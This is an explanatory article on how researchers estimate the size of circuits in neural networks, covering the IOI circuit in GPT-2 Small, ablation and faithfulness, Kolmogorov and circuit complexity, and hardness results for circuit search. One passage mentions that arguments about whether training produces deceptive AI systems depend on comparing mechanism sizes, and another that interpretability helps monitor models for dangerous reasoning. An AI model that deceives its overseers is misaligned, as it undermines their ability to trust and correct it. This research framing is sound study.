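# Estimating the size of circuits in neural networks

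## Circuits in neural networks and what their size means

In research on neural networks, a circuit is the part of a trained network that carries out one behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name. The term is used in mechanistic interpretability, a field whose researchers try to work out what a network's components do. They have to do this because nobody designs the components. Engineers design the training process, and in almost all cases they do not know what mechanisms it produces (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2025).

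Circuit size is the number of components in a circuit, counted as nodes, edges or weights. Several research groups have written programs that automatically search a network for circuits and return a circuit of a definite size. It is less clear how this size relates to the mechanism, because a program can find a circuit that works without showing that no smaller circuit would.

### The network as a graph

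A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every possible next token a score, called its logit. For each token in the text, it keeps a running list of numbers called the residual stream. Two kinds of component read from the residual stream and add their results back into it. Attention heads carry information from one token position to another, while MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons, or blocks of neurons) transform the information at a single position.

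Most of the work on circuit size uses GPT-2 Small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads (144 in all) and one MLP. To represent the model as a computational graph, researchers make each component a node and draw an edge from it to every later node that can read its output. Since all components add to the same residual stream, a head in the first layer has a direct edge to a head in the last layer. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) counts 158 nodes, including one for the input and one for the final logits, and roughly 32,000 edges.

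A head in the last layer can read from 144 sources: the input and the thirteen components in each of the eleven earlier layers. It has separate query, key and value inputs (the query and key determine which positions the head reads from, and the value determines what it copies), so this one head receives 432 edges. If we merge the three inputs into one, the graph shrinks to about 11,600 edges, although the network is unchanged. The graph can also be finer. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat the level of detail as a choice the researcher makes before the search begins, and the options they give include individual neurons and a separate node for every token position.

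### Ablation, faithfulness and the IOI circuit

The standard example is indirect object identification, or IOI. Given the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", GPT-2 Small continues with "John". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) looked for the circuit behind this behaviour. They measured the behaviour by the logit difference, the score of the correct name minus the score of the repeated name. Over 100,000 generated sentences, the average difference was 3.56, and the correct name scored higher 99.3% of the time.

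Researchers use ablation to learn which components a behaviour needs. They replace a component's activation (the numbers it outputs on a given input) with values that carry no information about that input, then see how the model's output changes. Three kinds of replacement are common.

- Zero ablation sets the activation to zero. Wang and colleagues got noisy results this way, perhaps because later components depend on a typical, non-zero value arriving.
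- Mean ablation uses an average over other inputs. For IOI, Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, so that no name was the right answer.
- Interchange ablation uses the activation from one other input. Conmy and colleagues prefer it, and cite the argument that zeros and averages take a network too far from the activations it could actually have.

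A circuit is a subgraph of the network's computational graph that researchers propose is responsible for one behaviour. They test the proposal by ablating everything outside the subgraph and measuring faithfulness, which is how closely the ablated network reproduces the full network's behaviour. There are several formulas for faithfulness, and researchers must also choose the threshold at which a subgraph counts as faithful.

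The circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand has 26 attention heads in seven classes. In rough outline, some heads detect that "Mary" has occurred twice. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it keeps the name mover heads from reading the repeated name. The name movers then copy the remaining name, "John", to the output. The other classes include heads that push against the correct answer, and backup heads that start to copy names only when the experimenter ablates the regular name movers. With all other heads ablated, the logit difference is 0.46 below the full model's, so the circuit achieves 87% of the full performance.

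The circuit's 26 heads are 18% of the 144 heads in the model. Wang and colleagues give the figure as 1.1% because they count each head at each token position as a separate node. Conmy and colleagues instead count 1,041 edges, about 3% of the graph. They also warn that circuits found by hand probably include some surplus edges and miss others that matter more. All these figures describe a circuit that Wang and colleagues studied with the MLP layers left running. When they ablated all the MLP layers after the first, the model could no longer do the task, so the circuit also relies on a good deal of computation that the count of 26 heads leaves out.

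### Four different sizes

Suppose someone asks how large a mechanism is. There are at least four quantities they might have in mind:

- Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that outputs a given object, here a complete description of what the network computes.
- The smallest equivalent circuit is the smallest circuit of any design that computes the same function, whether or not it occurs inside the network.
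- The smallest faithful circuit is the subgraph of the network with the fewest components that meets the chosen faithfulness threshold.
- The recovered circuit is whatever a particular search method returns.

A toy network shows how these come apart. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use one that takes two bits, x₁ and x₂, and has six nodes:

v₁ = x₂
v₂ = x₁
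v₃ = x₁
v₄ = x₁ ⊕ x₂
v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂
v₆ = x₂ ⊕ x₂

The sign ⊕ stands for exclusive or, which gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, so any value combined with itself gives 0. The network's output is v₁ ⊕ v₂ ⊕ v₃ ⊕ v₄ ⊕ v₅ ⊕ v₆. Since v₂ and v₃ cancel, as do v₄ and v₅, and v₆ is always 0, the output is x₂. Hadad and colleagues count a subgraph as faithful only if it gives exactly the network's output on all four possible inputs. By this test, the network has faithful circuits of five nodes (v₁ to v₅), three nodes (v₁, v₂ and v₃), two nodes (v₂ and v₄) and one node (v₁ alone).

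The smallest faithful circuit therefore has one node. The smallest equivalent circuit also has one node, if we count a node that copies x₂. These sizes can differ. A network with only the nodes v₂ and v₄ computes the same function, since x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂) = x₂. Neither node can be removed, so its smallest faithful circuit has two nodes. But its smallest equivalent circuit still has one, because the function has not changed.

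One would like to say in general that

smallest equivalent circuit ≤ smallest faithful circuit ≤ recovered circuit.

A recovered circuit that passes the test is a faithful subgraph, so the smallest faithful subgraph cannot be larger than it. A faithful subgraph is also a circuit that computes the function, so the smallest circuit of any design cannot be larger than the smallest faithful subgraph. This argument holds only under three conditions, and work on language models usually fails to meet at least one of them.

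All three sizes must be in the same units. An attention head in GPT-2 Small contains close to 200,000 weights, so a circuit of 26 such heads can't be meaningfully compared with a circuit of 26 logic gates by counting parts. The smallest equivalent circuit must be allowed to use any kind of part that the network uses.

Faithfulness must also mean exact agreement on the same inputs. The IOI circuit reaches 87% of GPT-2 Small's logit difference on sentences from fifteen templates. It doesn't exactly match the model even on those sentences, let alone on all other text, so it could well be smaller than any circuit that reproduces the model's function exactly. With a loose enough threshold, even an empty subgraph would count as faithful, but that wouldn't show that the function needs no circuit.

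The order holds only if the fixed values outside a circuit count as part of it. Hadad and colleagues write f_C(x | C̄ = α) for the output of a circuit C on input x when the components outside it, C̄, have fixed values α. The function that passes the test depends on both C and α. If the circuit's size leaves out α, it may leave out part of the mechanism, which a free-standing circuit would have to supply itself. This could be true of IOI. Mean ablation removes the identity of the name that a head outputs but, as Wang and colleagues note, preserves the fact that the head is outputting a name. Interchange ablation makes the problem worse because the replacement values can change from one prompt to the next, in which case they are not constants.

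Kolmogorov complexity does not fit into this order. It measures the length of the shortest program that computes a function, and a program can use a loop where a circuit has to repeat its parts. A small circuit guarantees a fairly short program, because the program can consist of a list of the circuit's gates and wires plus a fixed amount of code that reads the list. The reverse does not hold, because a short program may run for a very long time and become an enormous circuit when every step is written out. There is also no algorithm that computes Kolmogorov complexity in general.

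### What a successful search establishes

If the search program reports a subgraph of 500 edges that meets the faithfulness threshold, the smallest faithful circuit has at most 500 edges for that threshold, kind of ablation and set of test inputs. The program has found an upper bound, but not a lower bound, which is a size that the smallest faithful circuit cannot fall below.

The toy network shows how wide the gap can be. Suppose a search deletes one node at a time and keeps a deletion only if the output stays correct on every input. Deleting any node except v₆, which is always 0, changes the network's output. The search therefore deletes only v₆ and returns the other five nodes, whatever order it tries them in, although one node would be enough. Looking for a smaller circuit inside the one a search returns can also miss the smallest circuit. For example, the two-node circuit of v₂ and v₄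 contains no smaller faithful circuit, and the one-node circuit lies outside it.

The same thing happens in real networks. Wang and colleagues compared their 26-head IOI circuit with a 13-head circuit they call naive, made up of the name movers, the S-inhibition heads and six of the heads that detect repetition. The naive circuit's logit difference was 0.1 away from the full model's, against 0.46 for the larger circuit, and they treat the two as comparable. So by faithfulness alone, the IOI circuit is at least twice as large as it needs to be. They had a good reason to keep the other heads, many of which are backups, because the naive circuit departs from the model more readily under further ablations. The count of 26 therefore reflects a stricter requirement than being able to do the task.

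Khadka trained a program to find circuits in GPT-2 Small automatically by removing edges, then applied it to behaviours it had not been trained on. One was a simple syllogism, in which the model must say that statement B is true because it matches statement A. The program first returned 1,175 edges with a faithfulness score of 0.826, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the score with every edge cut. After a short round of further training on that behaviour, it returned 290 edges with a score of 0.920. The first circuit was therefore at least four times the size of the mechanism, since 290 edges is itself an upper bound.

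There are too many smaller subgraphs to check one by one. If we identify each subgraph with a set of edges, a graph with 32,000 edges has 2 to the power of 32,000 subgraphs, a number with more than 9,000 digits. A proof that no smaller circuit exists must therefore rule out vast numbers of subgraphs at once, without running them, which takes a different kind of argument from showing that a single circuit works.

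### Two meanings of circuit complexity

The term "circuit complexity" may confuse readers from computer science, where it already has a meaning. Theoretical computer scientists define a circuit as an arrangement of gates, each of which performs a basic operation such as AND, OR or NOT. The circuit complexity of a function is the number of gates in the smallest circuit that computes it, though some theorists instead study depth, the length of the longest path from input to output. Because the definition considers every possible circuit, this number depends only on the function and not on any trained network. Theorists usually study how the number grows as the input gets longer. They especially value lower bounds, which are very hard to prove. Strong enough lower bounds would show that P and NP are different, which would settle the field's most famous open problem.

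When interpretability researchers talk about the complexity of a circuit, they usually mean the size of a mechanism in one trained network. This size depends on the weights that training produced, and on how the researcher drew the graph and ablated the rest of the network. Two networks can compute the same function with mechanisms of different sizes, as the toy network and its two-node equivalent do. In computer science, circuit complexity corresponds to the size of the smallest equivalent circuit, measured in gates. Interpretability researchers want something closer to the size of the smallest faithful circuit, but they usually have only the size of a recovered one. Below, "circuit size" has the interpretability sense.

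### Why people want the number

One practical reason to estimate a circuit's size is to judge how much work it will take to understand the behaviour it produces. Hadad and colleagues say that smaller circuits are, by common convention, considered easier to interpret. According to Sharkey and colleagues, understanding a system's mechanisms can help people monitor it for dangerous reasoning, edit those mechanisms and predict what it will do in new situations. But they also note that individual neurons and attention heads often respond to several unrelated things, so smaller circuits may not always be easier to interpret. For example, a circuit of ten heads that each do five jobs may take longer to understand than a circuit of thirty simpler parts.

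Researchers also want to compare circuits across models. In a preliminary analysis of GPT-2 Medium, the next larger model in the family, Wang and colleagues again found that only a sparse set of heads acted directly on the output for IOI. Some of those heads did not read from the two names, however, which suggests a more complicated mechanism. With a reliable measure of size, researchers could say how much more complicated it is. They could also better test what Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, call the circuit hypothesis, the idea that networks might implement their capabilities through small circuits. A good upper bound on size can support the hypothesis for a given behaviour, but refuting it would require a lower bound, because a large recovered circuit may only mean that the search was poor.

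Finally, testing arguments that training favours simpler mechanisms requires measuring the size of the mechanisms themselves. Counting weights is not enough, because every network with the architecture of GPT-2 Small has the same number of weights, whatever it has learned. Some arguments about whether training would produce deceptive AI systems depend on comparing the size of a mechanism that deceives with the size of one that does not. Upper bounds on the two sizes cannot establish which mechanism is smaller. If a search finds a circuit with 300 edges for mechanism A and one with 500 for mechanism B, B's smallest faithful circuit could still have 200 edges while A's has 300.

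## What theory rules out

A computer could find a network's smallest equivalent circuit or smallest faithful circuit by trying every possibility in order of size. People discussing the size of a network's mechanisms often say that exact complexity is uncomputable, which is a theorem about Kolmogorov complexity and does not apply to these circuits. The search would take far too long on most networks, but there are more ways to work around a long search than around uncomputability.

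### Kolmogorov complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a finite string of bits x is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and then halts. The string could be a file of network weights or a table of a network's outputs. Changing the programming language changes K(x) by at most a constant that doesn't depend on x, because a program in one language can include an interpreter for another.

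The proof that no program computes K adapts an old puzzle, the Berry paradox. Consider "the smallest positive integer not definable in under sixty letters". The phrase has 57 letters, so it seems to define a number that no phrase so short can define. In English, we can blame the vague word "definable". With programs there is nothing vague to blame, and the puzzle becomes a proof:

1. Suppose that some program computes K(x) for every string x.
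2. Use it to write a second program, B, which contains a number n. B goes through all strings in order of length, computes K for each, and prints the first one it finds with K(x) greater than n.
3. B always finds such a string. There are fewer than 2^(n+1) programs of n bits or less, and each prints at most one string, so infinitely many strings are left over.
4. Now work out the length of B. Everything in it except n takes some fixed number of bits, c. Writing down n, with a marker for where it ends, takes roughly 2 log₂ n bits.
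5. Choose n so large that c + 2 log₂ n is less than n. If c is 10,000, then n = 20,000 will do, since B has only about 10,030 bits.
6. B prints a string that no program of 20,000 bits or less can print. But B is itself such a program, so the supposition in step 1 was false.

The theorem rules out a single method that computes K(x) for every string x. K(x) is still a definite number for each string, and people can work it out for some very short strings.

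A program can also approach K(x) from above. Its first estimate is the length of a program that contains x in full and prints it. It then runs all the shorter programs side by side, a few steps at a time, so that one that never halts can't hold up the rest. Whenever one of them prints x and halts, the estimate drops to that program's length if it is lower. The estimate eventually reaches K(x) and stays there, but nobody can tell when, because a shorter program may still be running and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine whether a program will ever halt. File compression also gives upper bounds on K without showing how far they are from the true value.

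Gregory Chaitin applied the Berry argument to proofs. Let F be a formal system, meaning a set of axioms and rules of inference, and assume that a program can list its theorems and that none of them are false. Chaitin's theorem is that there is a constant L, which depends on F, such that F cannot prove "K(x) is greater than L" for any string x. The proof uses a program that lists F's theorems until it reaches one of the form "K(x) is greater than n", then prints x. This program also has a fixed part plus about 2 log₂ n bits, so for large enough n it is shorter than n bits. If F proved a theorem of this form for such an n, the program would print x using fewer than n bits, and the theorem would be false.

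Only finitely many strings have K(x) of L or less, so infinitely many true statements of the form K(x) > L have no proof in F. L is also fairly small. For standard set theory, the usual foundation for mathematics, it is only a few kilobytes, because a program that lists the theorems fits in that space. The weights of GPT-2 Small take up about 500 megabytes. Someone may well compress them, but nobody could prove from the axioms of set theory that the shortest program for them is longer than a few kilobytes, even if it is hundreds of megabytes long.

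These results depend on letting programs run for any length of time. If we set a time limit, a computer can run every short program up to the limit and see which ones have printed x. Pinon, Jungers and Delvenne (2022), in *PAC-learning gains of Turing machines over circuits and neural networks*, compare learning methods that choose the shortest program with methods that choose the smallest circuit. They note that any computable time limit makes the search for the shortest program computable, even one as generous as 2^(2^(2^n)) steps for a function of n bits. A circuit has a built-in time limit because each gate operates only once, so the smallest circuit is computable even though the shortest program with no time limit is not.

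### The smallest equivalent circuit

A function with n input bits and one output bit has a truth table with 2^n rows, which lists its output for every possible input. A computer can find the smallest circuit for the function by checking all circuits with one gate, then all circuits with two, and so on, until one matches the truth table. The search rules out every smaller circuit, so it gives a lower bound on circuit size as well as an upper one. It always ends because any truth table can be written as a circuit, though the circuit may be large.

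The smallest circuits are known for very small functions. Donald Knuth found them for all of the about 4.3 billion functions of five bits, and none needs more than 12 two-input gates. With six bits there are already 1.8 × 10^19 functions.

Claude Shannon showed in 1949 that nearly all functions need enormous circuits. His argument compares the number of functions with the number of small circuits. A truth table has 2^n rows, each of which can hold 0 or 1, so there are 2^(2^n) functions. To describe a circuit with s gates, we choose for each gate one of the 16 possible operations on two bits, then choose where each of the two bits comes from, out of n inputs and s gates. This gives

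number of circuits with s gates ≤ (16 × (n + s)²)^s.

There are 2^1,048,576 functions from 20 bits to one bit, but fewer than 2^1,013,000 circuits with 30,000 gates. (This count includes smaller circuits, since we can pad them with idle gates.) Even if every circuit computed a different function, together they would compute fewer than one in 2^35,000 of the functions. So almost every function of 20 bits needs more than 30,000 gates. In general, almost all functions of n bits need about 2^n/n gates, and Oleg Lupanov proved in 1958 that none needs much more.

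Shannon's argument doesn't identify any particular function that needs many gates. To prove that one does, researchers usually fix its inputs to 0 or 1 one at a time and show that each step makes several gates redundant. The bounds proved this way are far smaller than Shannon's. For circuits that can use any two-input gate, Norbert Blum proved in 1984 that a particular function of n inputs needs about 3n gates. Magnus Find, Alexander Golovnev, Edward Hirsch and Alexander Kulikov raised the constant to 3 + 1/86 in 2016, and Jiatu Li and Tianqi Yang raised it to 3.1 in 2022. These bounds omit terms that grow more slowly than n. For circuits without exclusive-or gates, the record is 5n, from 2002.

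For a function of 20 inputs, a lower bound of 3.1n is 62 gates, but almost all such functions need more than 30,000. Useful bounds are even harder to prove for a language model. GPT-2 Small accepts up to 1,024 tokens from a vocabulary of about 50,000, so its input takes roughly 16,000 bits, and its truth table would have more than 2^16,000 rows. If somebody proved a lower bound of 3.1n for the function it computes, that bound would be around 50,000 gates. The model does on the order of 100 billion multiplications for an input of that length, and each multiplication takes many gates.

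A short program can specify a function that needs a huge circuit if the program is allowed to run for a very long time. It can list all functions of n bits, try all small circuits on each, and select the first function that none of them computes. Pinon and colleagues use a function of this sort to show that a learning method that prefers short programs may need fewer examples than one that prefers small circuits, by a factor of about 2^n/n. If programs must finish within n^c steps, the factor they can establish this way falls to at most about n^c log² n, though for any c above 1 it is still at least nearly proportional to n. So the gap between Kolmogorov complexity and circuit size comes largely from very slow programs.

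#### The Minimum Circuit Size Problem

The Minimum Circuit Size Problem (MCSP) is the task of deciding, given a truth table and a number s, whether some circuit with at most s gates computes that table.

MCSP is in NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps is at most some fixed power of the input's length. For MCSP, the proof is the circuit itself. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as everything in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. If P and NP are different, as nearly all computer scientists believe, no polynomial-time method solves an NP-hard problem in every case.

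Nobody has proved that MCSP is NP-hard. Leonid Levin, who discovered NP-completeness independently of Stephen Cook, reportedly delayed publishing his work because he hoped to include a result of this kind. There is still good evidence that the problem is hard. Valentine Kabanets and Jin-Yi Cai showed in 2000 that a fast method for MCSP would break the pseudorandom functions that modern cryptography relies on. In 2015, Cody Murray and Ryan Williams explained why NP-hardness is so difficult to prove by showing that an ordinary proof would also separate the complexity classes EXP and ZPP, which is a long-standing open problem.

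Two variants of the minimum circuit size problem that look more like neural networks are NP-hard under randomized reductions. Rahul Ilango, Bruno Loff and Igor Oliveira proved this in 2020 for functions with many output bits, and Shuichi Hirahara proved it in 2022 for truth tables with some rows left blank. Testing a circuit on a few thousand prompts resembles the second variant, because it leaves nearly all the rows blank.

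Adolfi and colleagues consider work on MCSP too general to apply to interpretability. One difference is that interpretability researchers start with a network rather than a truth table, which makes the problem harder relative to the size of the input, because a small network can have an enormous truth table. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) shows how to turn any circuit of logic gates into an equivalent multilayer perceptron in polynomial time. A logical formula can therefore be turned into a network. If no setting of its variables makes the formula true, the network always outputs 0, and its smallest equivalent circuit is a constant with no gates. A fast method for finding the smallest equivalent circuit of every network would therefore determine whether any given formula can be true, which is the satisfiability problem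 (SAT), the first problem proved to be NP-complete.

#### Natural proofs

In 1994, Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich found a reason why lower bounds for specific functions have been so hard to prove. They pointed out that the known proofs share a form, which they called natural. Each proof identifies a property that a large share of all functions have but no function with a small circuit has, and that a computer can check quickly from a function's truth table.

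The property used in a natural proof also gives an efficient test for telling random truth tables from those of functions with small circuits. Cryptographers have good reason to believe that no such test exists, because they build functions with small circuits whose outputs can't be told from random ones by any efficient test anyone has tried. If they are right, no natural proof can show that a function needs more than a polynomial number of gates. A fast method for the minimum circuit size problem (MCSP) would also provide such a test, which is the basis of Kabanets and Cai's result.

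The natural-proofs barrier doesn't affect bounds like 3.1n, and it doesn't rule out proofs that take another form. It also concerns circuits of any design, whereas a proof that GPT-2 Small contains no faithful circuit of fewer than 200 edges for some task would only have to rule out subgraphs of GPT-2 Small. The barrier therefore doesn't prevent such a proof. This is one reason for interpretability researchers to ask about the smallest faithful circuit rather than the smallest equivalent circuit.

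### The smallest faithful circuit

A network has finitely many subgraphs. Given a kind of ablation, a faithfulness threshold and a finite set of test inputs, a computer can test the subgraphs from smallest to largest and stop at the first that passes. So the size of the smallest faithful circuit is computable.

The 32,491 edges of GPT-2 Small allow about 6 × 10^9,780 subgraphs, and considering only small ones doesn't help much. There are about 3 × 10^20 ways to choose five edges, and a computer that tested a million of them per second would need more than nine million years to test them all.

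A problem can have a huge number of candidate solutions and still be easy to solve. There are many routes between two cities, but navigation software finds the shortest one quickly because every part of the shortest route is itself the shortest route between its endpoints. To argue that no similarly fast method exists for finding circuits, we have to show that such a method would also quickly solve problems that computer scientists already believe to be hard.

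Adolfi and colleagues do this for multilayer perceptrons, which have no attention heads. Each neuron is a node, and circuit size is the number of neurons in the circuit. For most of their results, they delete all the neurons outside the circuit, which amounts to zero ablation. They call a circuit sufficient if it then gives exactly the same output as the full network, so sufficiency is faithfulness with no tolerance for error.

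The proof in Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, an earlier and shorter paper, uses the clique problem. Suppose we have a list of which guests at a party know each other, and want to know whether some group of k guests all know each other. This problem is NP-complete. We can turn it into a question about circuits by building a network with four layers:

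- an input neuron, which we switch on;
- a neuron for each guest, which fires when the input neuron does;
- a neuron for each pair of guests who know each other, which fires only if the neurons for both guests fire;
- an output neuron, which fires only if at least k(k − 1)/2 pair neurons fire, the number of pairs in a group of k.

Let k be 4, and suppose that at least six pairs of guests know each other, so that the full network's output neuron fires. A sufficient circuit must then include the input neuron, the output neuron and at least six pair neurons. If the circuit can have only 12 neurons, at most four can be guest neurons. Four guests form only six pairs, so all four must know each other. The network therefore has a sufficient circuit of 12 neurons exactly when the party has a group of four mutual acquaintances. With k = 4 a computer could check every group, but the number of groups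 grows very quickly with k. A method that quickly found the smallest sufficient circuit in every network would also solve the clique problem quickly.

#### The results for different questions

Adolfi and colleagues extend this approach to a family of questions about circuits. Each question has a version for given inputs, often just one, and a version in which the answer must hold for all possible inputs. Their results involve three more complexity classes. For a coNP-complete problem, "no" answers have short proofs. Σ₂ᵖ, read "sigma-two-p", contains problems of the form "is there a circuit such that, for every input, the outputs agree?", and its hardest problems are probably harder than anything in NP. #P-complete problems involve counting solutions, which is at least as hard as finding out whether any exist.

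| Question | Given inputs | All inputs | Do fixed parameters help? | Does approximation help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient circuit: do at most u neurons reproduce the output on their own? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | No | No |
| Minimal sufficient circuit: the same, with no smaller sufficient circuit inside it | NP-complete | NP-hard | No | Open |
| Counting: how many sufficient circuits are there? | #P-complete | #P-hard | No | Not applicable |
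| Ablation: does removing at most u neurons change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard | No | No |
| Clamping: does fixing at most u neurons at a given value change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard | No | No |
| Patching: does copying the activations of at most k neurons from another input carry over that input's output? | NP-complete | NP-hard | No | No |
| Necessary circuit: do at most k neurons include a member of every sufficient circuit? | NP-hard | NP-hard | No | No |
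| Robustness: does the output survive the removal of any k neurons from a set H? | coNP-complete | coNP-hard | Yes, if H is small; for all inputs, if there are also few input neurons | Open |
| Quasi-minimal sufficient circuit: a sufficient circuit of any size, with one neuron known to be essential to it | Polynomial time | Open | Not needed | Not applicable |
| Quasi-minimal patching: the same for patching | Polynomial time | Open | Not needed | Not applicable |
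| Gnostic neurons: do at least k neurons respond strongly to one set of inputs and weakly to another? | Polynomial time | Open | Not needed | Not applicable |

Necessary circuits bear on lower bounds because every sufficient circuit must include at least one neuron from each necessary circuit. The ablation question concerns a weaker kind of set, called a blocking set. Removing a blocking set from the full network changes the output, but a sufficient circuit can still contain none of it. In the toy network, removing v₂ changes the output, yet v₁ alone is a faithful circuit. Every faithful circuit has to include part of a blocking set only if adding components to a faithful circuit always leaves it faithful. The smallest set of either kind is hard to find.

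Some hard problems become manageable if a certain quantity, called a parameter, stays small. Barceló and colleagues give the example of choosing at most k points in a graph so that every line touches at least one of them. This takes about 2^k × G steps for a graph of size G, which is fine for a large graph if k is small. Most experts believe that the clique problem has no method of this kind, and if they are right, the search for sufficient circuits has none either. The network built from the party always has four layers, one input neuron, one output neuron and weights of at most 1, so keeping these quantities small doesn't make the search manageable. Limiting the size of the requested circuit doesn't either. The search does become manageable if the whole network is small, but that doesn't help researchers who study large networks.

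Adolfi and colleagues rule out fast approximation methods that always come within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest circuit. They also rule out methods that can come within any chosen percentage of the smallest size, taking more computing time as the percentage shrinks, and several kinds of method that are right with high probability or on nearly all networks. For sufficient circuits, the results leave open whether a fast method could always come within some large fixed factor, such as ten. Even a method that crude would be valuable, because if it returned a circuit of 500 neurons, we would know that no sufficient circuit has fewer than 50.

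#### One input or all inputs

The gap between NP and Σ₂ᵖ reflects how hard it is to check a circuit. We can check one input by running the circuit and the network and comparing the results, but there is probably no general way to check that they agree on every input without going through all of them.

Barceló and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern for questions about a network's input, where the aim is to explain one decision. One problem is to find the smallest set of input features that settles the output, whatever values the others take. For example, a journal's automatic system might reject any paper that is over ten pages and in small type, regardless of its other features. Finding the smallest such set is Σ₂ᵖ-complete for multilayer perceptrons, and even checking a proposed set is coNP-complete.

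For a single layer of weights, by contrast, finding the smallest set takes only polynomial time. Each feature adds its own fixed amount to the total, so we can sort the features by how much they support the decision and take them from the top. This method fails for deeper networks because the effect of one feature depends on the others. The same is true of removing components from a circuit. In the toy network, removing v₄ changes the output unless v₅ is removed too.

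Barceló and colleagues also prove that finding the smallest number of input features one must change to reverse a decision is strictly harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6, under standard assumptions and a restriction on the precision of the weights. This is consistent with the earlier result about depth, because the problem is NP-hard even for shallow networks and harder still for deeper ones.

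Adolfi and colleagues suggest that the gap partly explains why some circuits look faithful on a dataset but behave differently from the network on other inputs. This is plausible, but often a simpler explanation is that the researcher tested the circuit only on sentences from a few templates, and nothing in the search required the circuit to match the network on other inputs.

#### What a fast search can guarantee

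The problems that do have fast methods have weaker requirements. A quasi-minimal circuit has one known neuron that it can't do without, but any number of the others may be unnecessary. Adolfi and colleagues find such a circuit by binary search. They put the neurons in some order and consider removing the first one, the first two, and so on. The output is right with nothing removed and wrong with everything removed, so it must go from right to wrong between two neighbouring steps. They test the middle of the list and continue in the half that still starts right and ends wrong, until only those two steps remain. For a list of 32,491 items, this takes about 15 tests.

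Suppose we run the binary search on the toy network, removing nodes in the order v₆, v₅, v₄, v₃, v₂, v₁. The first test, halfway along, leaves v₁, v₂ and v₃, which is a faithful circuit. The remaining steps have no exact middle, so the next test could leave either two nodes or one. If it leaves v₁ and v₂, the output is wrong, and the search returns v₁, v₂ and v₃, with v₃ as the essential node. If it leaves only v₁, the search returns the smallest circuit. The three-node circuit contains the one-node circuit, so we can infer very little about a circuit's size from its having an essential node. Both are smaller than the five-node circuit that one-at-a-time deletion returns, because the binary search skips the step where that method gets stuck.

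According to Adolfi and colleagues, the automated search method of Conmy and colleagues, which removes components one at a time, is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. It runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to solve the harder problems in general. Adolfi and colleagues think this also explains several complaints about such methods, including that the circuits contain surplus components and that results vary widely between tasks.

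### What hardness implies for trained networks

All the hardness results concern the worst case. Unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time method finds the smallest circuit in every network. The proof needs only some networks to be hard, and it uses untrained networks that encode graph problems. Small circuits might be much easier to find in trained networks.

SAT is an encouraging precedent. It is NP-complete, but modern solvers routinely handle industrial formulas with millions of variables, because formulas that arise in practice tend to have structure the solvers can exploit. For the NP-complete questions in the table, Adolfi and colleagues point out that a computer can translate each case into a SAT formula and give it to a solver. No one knows how to do this for the Σ₂ᵖ-complete version. For a large language model, the formula would have to encode an enormous amount of arithmetic, so I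 expect the approach to be useful mainly for small networks.

Adolfi and colleagues doubt, based on the evidence so far, that trained networks are easy cases. They cite studies in which search methods disagree with each other or return unfaithful circuits. This evidence is fairly weak, because a poor method can fail on an easy problem, and nobody knows the true minimum circuit size for the large networks in those studies. Adolfi and colleagues also discuss redundancy, which could make the search easier, since a network with many circuits for one behaviour offers more chances to find one. But it would then be less clear which circuit is the explanation.

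The theorems differ from work on language models in other ways too. They require exact agreement, whereas the IOI circuit recovers 87% of a logit difference, and Adolfi and colleagues leave approximate outputs for future work. The theorems are also about circuits of neurons in a perceptron. Since transformers contain perceptrons, the results carry over to searches for circuits of neurons in transformers, but they don't directly cover searches over attention heads and edges. Finally, complexity classes describe how the work grows as networks get larger, but GPT-2 Small is one network of a fixed size. Once we have settled the task, the ablation and the threshold, its smallest faithful circuit has a definite number of edges, and no theorem about networks in general rules out finding that number by studying this one. Barceló and colleagues raise a similar concern about their own work, and would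 like to see an analysis based on whatever makes particular models hard to interpret in practice.

The theory helps explain why upper bounds are much easier to obtain than lower bounds. If a network has a sufficient circuit of 300 neurons for some input, anyone can prove it by presenting the circuit, and a computer can check it in one run. The claim that no such circuit exists is a "no" answer to an NP-complete question. Unless NP equals coNP, which most theorists think unlikely, some true claims of this kind have no short proof. A particular network may still have a short proof if its structure rules out many subgraphs at once.

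### Where uncomputability applies

Of the size measures considered here, only Kolmogorov complexity (K) is uncomputable. This holds even though a network has finitely many inputs, and so a finite table of outputs, because K is uncomputable even for finite strings. The shortest program that prints the table might run for longer than anyone could predict. By Chaitin's theorem, we also can't prove that K is large for any particular network.

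The smallest equivalent circuit is computable, but searching for it is infeasible for a language model, and the general lower bounds that theorists can prove are too small to be useful. The smallest faithful circuit is also computable, though hard to find in the worst case. It is the only one of the three for which we can realistically hope to prove a useful lower bound on a real network, because the proof only has to cover that network's subgraphs and can use anything we learn about how the network works.

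## Deciding what to count

The smallest faithful circuit for a task has a definite size only after researchers decide what counts as a component, how to ablate the rest of the network, how to score the behaviour, which prompts to use and what score is good enough. Each of these choices can change the size severalfold, even for the same network.

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) listed six choices that define an ablation: how finely to draw the graph, whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths, what values to put in, which token positions to change, whether to destroy the signal or restore it, and whether to do this to the circuit or to everything outside it. No two of the seven earlier studies they compared had made the same six choices. In their experiments, seemingly minor variations often changed a circuit's faithfulness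 score a great deal. They concluded that the ablation partly determines what task the circuit has to perform, so the best circuit can differ between ablations.

### The unit

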